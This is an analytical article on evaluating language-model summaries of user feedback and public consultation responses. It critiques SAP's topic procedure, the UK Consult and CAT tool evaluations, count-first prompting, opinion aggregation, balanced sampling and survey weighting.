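After the first two prompts failed, product teams at SAP asked for summaries organized by the topics the company already used to sort comments. Loop and colleagues then developed the procedure below. The right-hand column lists the failure that each step seems best suited to prevent.

| Step | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| 1. A classifier assigns each comment to one or more of ten topics, such as usability, errors and performance. | Praise and criticism of the same feature ending up far apart |
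| 2. The team leaves out products with fewer than 20 comments. | Generalising from a few people |
| 3. The language model summarises each topic that has at least four comments (more for products with many comments). | Too much weight on a single comment |
| 4. For each topic, the model lists the ID numbers and exact words of the comments it used. | Unsupported claims |
| 5. Team members check the summary against these excerpts and delete or merge points that lack support. | Unsupported claims |
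| 6. They choose excerpts for the report in the same proportions of positive and negative as the comments. | Over-weighted complaints |
| 7. People responsible for the product review the report before it goes out. | Errors the team missed |

The finished summary usually covers the four topics with the most comments, with each topic's name as a heading. Fixed headings should also make one quarter's report look more like the next.

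Some of these safeguards are weaker than they look. The four-comment minimum applies to topics, not opinions, so if four people made unrelated points about usability, the summary could still present one of them as a common view. The prompt also relies on the model to apply the minimum, although a simple program could count the labels without error. Matching the excerpts to the mix of comments does not control how much of the summary is criticism. The team makes sure the summary includes something positive if there are positive excerpts, but that could be one phrase or half the paragraph.

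Loop and colleagues report that the new procedure gave better results, but they did not measure the improvement. They also changed several things at once, so it is unclear which changes helped. Adding a detailed product description to the prompt did not improve the summaries, so a lack of background information was probably not the main problem. The procedure is a poor test of whether missing counts caused the problems, because the model receives labelled comments but no totals, and the published wording still follows the form "Some users commented that".

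### Errors in the topic labels

The classifier makes mistakes of its own. Two people had labelled 8,757 comments by hand, and Loop and colleagues used these to train it and score it on each topic. Precision is the share of the comments given a label that really belong to the topic. Recall is the share of the comments belonging to the topic that received the label. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

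It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either part is low. These are the results for six of the ten topics. The last column, which is recall divided by precision, shows how many comments the classifier would assign to a topic for every 100 that belong there.

| Topic | Precision | Recall | F1 | Comments assigned per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 90 |
| Performance | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 88 |
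| Usability | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 87 |
| Integration | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 64 |
| Visual design | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 67 |
| Other | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 69 |

The classifier undercounts every topic, but some much more than others, which can change their order. If 80 comments concerned integration and 60 concerned licensing, it would count about 51 and 54, putting licensing first. Small topics may disappear. If a product has six comments about integration, a recall of 0.49 gives the classifier only about a one in three chance of finding at least four of them, though comments mislabelled as integration could bring the count up to four.

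Two people regularly check and correct the labels, which would remove many of these errors. Loop and colleagues do not say whether this happens before the comments go to the language model.

### Consult, a tool for public consultations

Governments have tested the sorting step far more thoroughly than SAP has. The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, and a team called the Incubator for AI has built a tool, Consult, to help analyse them. Consult first proposes a list of themes for each question. Officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more themes, a step known as theme mapping. Officials interpret the results using a dashboard that shows how often each theme appears.

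To score the mapping, the team compares Consult's themes with a reviewer's. Suppose someone writes that the expenses app has slow search, too many menus and tiny buttons on a phone. If the reviewer assigns all three themes and Consult assigns only the first two, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The team averages F1 over all responses that have themes. SAP calculated F1 separately for each topic, so its scores are not comparable with Consult's.

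In the largest test, reported in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on health and disability benefits. An earlier test, in Makinson, Lowe and colleagues' *Consult Evaluation* (2025), used a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as injections. The figures for a review of the water sector come from a UK government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

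| Consultation | F1, Consult and a reviewer | F1, two reviewers or groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures (Scotland) | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water sector | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Health and disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The water review has two scores because two groups of reviewers took part. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The Independent Commission that ran the review used Consult to help identify key themes and cited the comparison with human reviewers as assurance that it worked.

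The press release adds that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison is unfair because Consult had two chances to match a group, while each group had only one.

### Blind and non-blind review

In the benefits consultation, Consult's mapping was closer to a reviewer's than two reviewers' mappings were to each other. The Incubator for AI concluded that the tool was at least as good as a human process. However, the reviewers started from the themes Consult had ticked and changed any they disagreed with.

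This is a non-blind review, which favours the tool in two ways. First, reviewers tend to stay close to a suggested answer, which is called anchoring. The median reviewer spent 19 seconds on a response, and leaving the ticks alone was the quickest option. Second, even without anchoring, reviewers who edit the same answer independently tend to end up closer to that answer than to each other. Suppose Consult assigns a response to theme A, one reviewer adds B, and another adds C. Consult's F1 is 0.67 with each reviewer, but the reviewers' F1 with each other is only 0.5. Consult appears to agree with people better than they agree among themselves, although each reviewer thinks it missed a theme.

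In a blind review, people match responses to themes without seeing the tool's answers. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports both kinds of review for a similar tool, which the department built with the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre. The tool uses several language models to classify each response and assigns a theme only if most of them agree.

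| Type of review | Responses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | About 9,100 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Non-blind | 720 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Anchoring probably explains part of the difference, but the two tests also used different questions. In the blind test, the tool applied themes that people had written. In the other test, it applied its own themes, which officials had edited.

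In the blind test, the tool found most of the themes that people had found but also added many that they had not, an error that the other test doesn't show. If the averages held for every response, it would have assigned about a quarter more themes than people did (0.90 ÷ 0.71 = 1.27). Reviewers in the live tests complained that it sometimes inferred more than the comments said.

The Department for Transport also used kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, to compare the tool with human coders. On a survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine, where the reviewer had seen the tool's answers, kappa was 0.92 between the tool and a person and 0.75 between two people. On a transport question that two government researchers had coded without seeing the tool's answers, kappa was 0.60 between the tool and a researcher and 0.77 between the two researchers. Each comparison used only 50 responses.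 On eight larger sets that crowdworkers had coded blind, the tool agreed with individual workers slightly better than they agreed with one another. The tool therefore seems to match ordinary coders, but there is less evidence that it matches specialists.

Scores can also change a lot between rounds. Consult separately mapped responses that people submitted through a campaign website about the benefits changes. In the first round, its F1 scores with the reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers scored 0.48 with each other. In the next round, with a single reviewer for each response, Consult scored 0.86. A jump that large suggests that the score depends heavily on who reviews the responses or how clear the themes are, though the evaluation describes it as an encouraging improvement.

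### What happens to the counts and to rare comments

The Incubator for AI argues that for policy, the order of the themes matters more than the exact counts. Among themes that appeared in at least 5% of responses to the benefits consultation, reviewers' corrections moved the average theme by half a place in the ranking, and moved only four of 140 by more than two places. Errors in individual responses therefore had little effect on the overall ranking.

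Sorting errors can still change which theme ranks first. On one question in the Scottish test, Consult assigned 318 responses to the most common theme and 277 to the next. After corrections, the counts were 250 and 329, so the top two themes changed places. Makinson and colleagues describe such effects as negligible, but this one might matter to a manager choosing one problem to fix.

The transport tool shows a confidence interval beside each theme's share, calculated by repeatedly resampling the responses. The interval accounts for chance variation in who responded, but not for mistakes in mapping responses to themes. With 25,000 responses, the interval for a theme with a 20% share would be about half a percentage point either way, even if the tool had wrongly assigned hundreds of responses to that theme.

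A fixed list of themes can also hide a comment that fits none of them. In the Scottish test, reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, sometimes by mistake, while Consult used it only 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", because Consult had treated a comment with an unlisted reason as one with no reason. In product feedback, the single report of lost files could be missed in this way. The Department for Transport tries to prevent this by having its tool search separately for "golden insights", rare points that may matter for policy.

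### Why accurate mapping does not make a summary accurate

Both government tests scored labels and counts, and people wrote the reports, so neither test measured the accuracy of a written summary. A company that has a language model write the text needs to test that text too, because the model can summarize comments inaccurately even when they were labeled correctly.

Suppose 500 people comment and 60 of the comments mention search, 40 to complain and 20 to compliment it. A classifier that assigns exactly those 60 to "Search" has a perfect F1 score for that topic. The model that writes the summary could still write that users praised the search function, without mentioning the complaints, or that most commenters find it slow, when at most 40 of the 500 said so. Citing the IDs of real comments would not rule out either statement, because a real comment may not support the claim it is cited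 for.

Narrower themes reduce the first risk. If the theme is "Search is slow" instead of "Search", the count gives a manager most of the information they want. A program could reduce the second by inserting the number into the finished text, so that the model never has to choose between "some" and "most". The Department for Transport's guidance, however, favours phrases such as "a dominant view" over exact percentages, because the coding contains errors and people chose whether to respond. Those are good reasons to round a figure and describe who responded, but not to leave the figure out.

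### Asking the model to count first

REFER, the study by Huang and colleagues, tests the effect of missing counts most directly, using sets of product reviews and political tweets split evenly or three to one. It draws on the idea from psychology that people reason better about "30 out of 100 cases" than about abstract probabilities. The prompt told the model first to count the positive and negative reviews, then to write a balanced summary that reflected those numbers. Unlike fairness training or polarity calibration, this requires no change to the model.

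They added the counting instruction to several prompts. The table shows the percentage of product-review summaries that under-represented one side, so lower is better.

| Model | Plain prompt | Plain, count first | "Step by step" prompt | "Step by step", count first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.6 | 58.8 | 57.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.7 | 53.3 | 55.2 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4o | 55.4 | 56.7 | 54.9 | 52.7 |
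| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2 | 62.2 | 56.2 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.2 | 59.7 | 58.2 | 55.6 |

(The caption in the paper gives the signs of the changes the other way round, but the text makes sense only if a minus means a fairer summary.)

Added to a plain prompt, the instruction to count made four of the five models slightly less fair on this measure. Combined with a request to think step by step, it helped four of the five, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points, but more than half of the summaries still failed. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B skipped the counting and went straight to assessing the product, while the 70B version counted first.

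Huang and colleagues also tested a prompt that contained the true counts, on all but the smallest model. It produced the fairest summaries on both measures they used to check whether a summary keeps the proportions between the two sides. The counting prompt also asked for a summary that reflected the frequencies, so the main difference was whether the model had to find the numbers itself. Missing or wrong counts were therefore probably part of the cause of unfair summaries, even with only eight reviews to read. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and a 2026 model might count eight reviews perfectly. It would have more trouble with several hundred, so supplying counts could still help at that scale.

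The results for political tweets suggest another problem. Nearly all the scores were between 65% and 67%, whatever the model or prompt, and two thirds of the sets had an uneven split. A summary that gave each side half the space would pass on every even set and, at the usual tolerance of 0.8, fail on every uneven one. So the summaries may have been split about evenly regardless of the source, as SAP's were when the prompt asked for positive and negative parts. Or the program that attributed the text to each side may have tended to divide it evenly, in which case the scores are weak evidence about the summaries.

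### Merging opinions before writing

Aghaebe and colleagues took the decision about balance away from the writing model altogether. Their January 2026 method, belief-level aggregation, has three steps:

1. A language model reads each film review and records whether the critic was positive or negative about seven aspects, such as plot, pacing and performances.
2. An algorithm merges these records into one description of the film.
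3. A language model turns each merged opinion into a sentence and then combines the sentences into a paragraph.

In the second step, the algorithm considers every possible description *ω* and measures how far it disagrees with each critic. It then chooses the one with the lowest total:

total disagreement = *f*(*d*(*ω*, critic 1), …, *d*(*ω*, critic *n*))

Here *d* is the distance between the description and a critic's record, and *f* combines the distances. Suppose six critics like the pacing and four dislike it. If *f* adds the distances, calling the pacing good contradicts four critics and calling it bad contradicts six, so the method selects "good". It would give the same answer if all ten critics liked the pacing, so the description would not show that four disagreed. The published method averages the results when several descriptions tie and allows for mixed opinions, so it may preserve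 more of the disagreement than this simple version.

Aghaebe and colleagues compared sorting and counting the reviews first with a prompt that had the model merge all the reviews while writing. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they reflected how common each opinion was, how clearly they showed disagreement, and whether the reviews supported their claims.

| Writing model | Prevalence, direct → merged first | Disagreement, direct → merged first | Support, direct → merged first |
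|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.31 → 6.62 | 1.18 → 6.42 | 2.16 → 7.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.52 → 6.96 | 3.25 → 6.79 | 4.96 → 8.31 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.87 → 6.80 | 6.68 → 6.63 | 8.19 → 8.17 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.67 → 6.93 | 6.36 → 6.71 | 8.73 → 8.20 |
| GPT-5 | 6.83 → 6.23 | 6.66 → 5.13 | 8.11 → 8.52 |

Merging the opinions first greatly improved the Llama models' summaries and made little difference to the Qwen models'. GPT-5 conveyed prevalence and disagreement less well, though its claims were slightly better supported. Combining the opinions was evidently a large part of the difficulty for weak models. Some of their gain may come from having a shorter text to summarize, because they often produced incomplete or unusable output from the direct prompt. A strong model may lose useful detail when it sees only the merged opinions.

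The scores depend on the judgment of one language model. Aghaebe and colleagues read the summaries for 50 films themselves and saw the same pattern, but they had chosen films where the methods' scores clearly differed. Professional critics also write at length about predictable aspects of a film, while the first step would have almost nothing to record from a user who writes only "It's great."

### Choosing a balanced sample

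A company with too many comments for one prompt can select some of them. The July 2026 paper *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* describes ways to do this without changing the mix. Classifiers first label each comment by sentiment, emotion and topic. The simplest method then sets a quota for each label:

quota = size of the sample × the label's share of all the comments

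For a sample of 100 comments from SAP's application survey, the quotas would be 67 negative, 17 mixed and 15 positive, with one place left over from rounding. The program goes through the comments from most to least relevant and adds each one unless it would exceed a quota. Two slower methods balance a comment's relevance against how far adding it would shift the sample from the original mix.

Sorting and counting comments first addresses skewed selection, such as Weibo's bias toward positive posts, and reduces the amount of text the model has to read. The paper reports better coverage and balance than ordinary summaries of Amazon reviews, TripAdvisor reviews and posts on X, with far fewer tokens. However, it mainly measured topic coverage and similarity of meaning, which would not show whether complaints took up too much of a summary.

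The program measures relevance by counting how many of the main topics' key words a comment contains. It doesn't adjust for length, so long, detailed comments come first. At SAP, the 15 places for positive comments would go to the few users who explained what they liked, and comments like "It's great" would seldom be included. If complaints gain space because praise is vague, this might reduce the tilt toward complaints, but it would also make the praise look more thoughtful than it usually was.

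Sampling is a poor way to find rare faults. A single report of lost files among 5,000 comments has a 2% chance of appearing in a random sample of 100, and probably less in a sample that favours the main topics.

### People who wrote nothing

All of these methods start from the comments. The Department for Transport warns that because people choose whether to respond to a consultation, the share of respondents who raise a theme is not the share of the public who hold that view. Better counting measures the share of respondents more accurately, but it does not show how common the view is among the public.

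Survey researchers try to correct for this by weighting. Each respondent in a group receives

weight = the group's share of the population ÷ its share of the respondents

Suppose 20% of a product's users open it daily and 80% occasionally, but half of the commenters are daily users. Each daily commenter gets a weight of 0.4 and each occasional commenter 1.6. If 70% of the daily commenters and 40% of the occasional ones are unhappy, the overall unhappy share is 55% unweighted and 46% weighted. Raking, the method SAP uses for its satisfaction scores, extends this to several characteristics. It adjusts the weights so that commenters match the user base on one characteristic, then the next, and repeats until all of them match.

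Weighting works only if the commenters in each group resemble the rest of that group. Suppose unhappy users in both groups were twice as likely to comment as happy ones. Then about 54% of daily users and 25% of occasional users would be unhappy, or 31% overall. Weighting would move the estimate from 55% to 46%, less than halfway to the true 31%. Loop and colleagues acknowledge that no method can accurately measure or entirely remove this bias.

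Most people who answer SAP's surveys give a rating without a comment, and SAP could use those ratings to partly correct for who chooses to comment. In the application survey, 92% of dissatisfied commenters, 76% of neutral ones and 37% of satisfied ones left negative comments. If all respondents were, say, 30% dissatisfied, 20% neutral and 50% satisfied, weighting the comments to match would lower the negative share from 67% to 61%. This assumes that people who left no comment would have written much the same things as commenters with the same rating. It also doesn't account for users who never opened the survey.

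Weighting can't correct for a group that left no comments. If nobody who uses a screen reader commented, the summary will not mention the buttons they cannot operate. To learn about those problems, the company would have to contact a random sample of its users or approach screen reader users directly.
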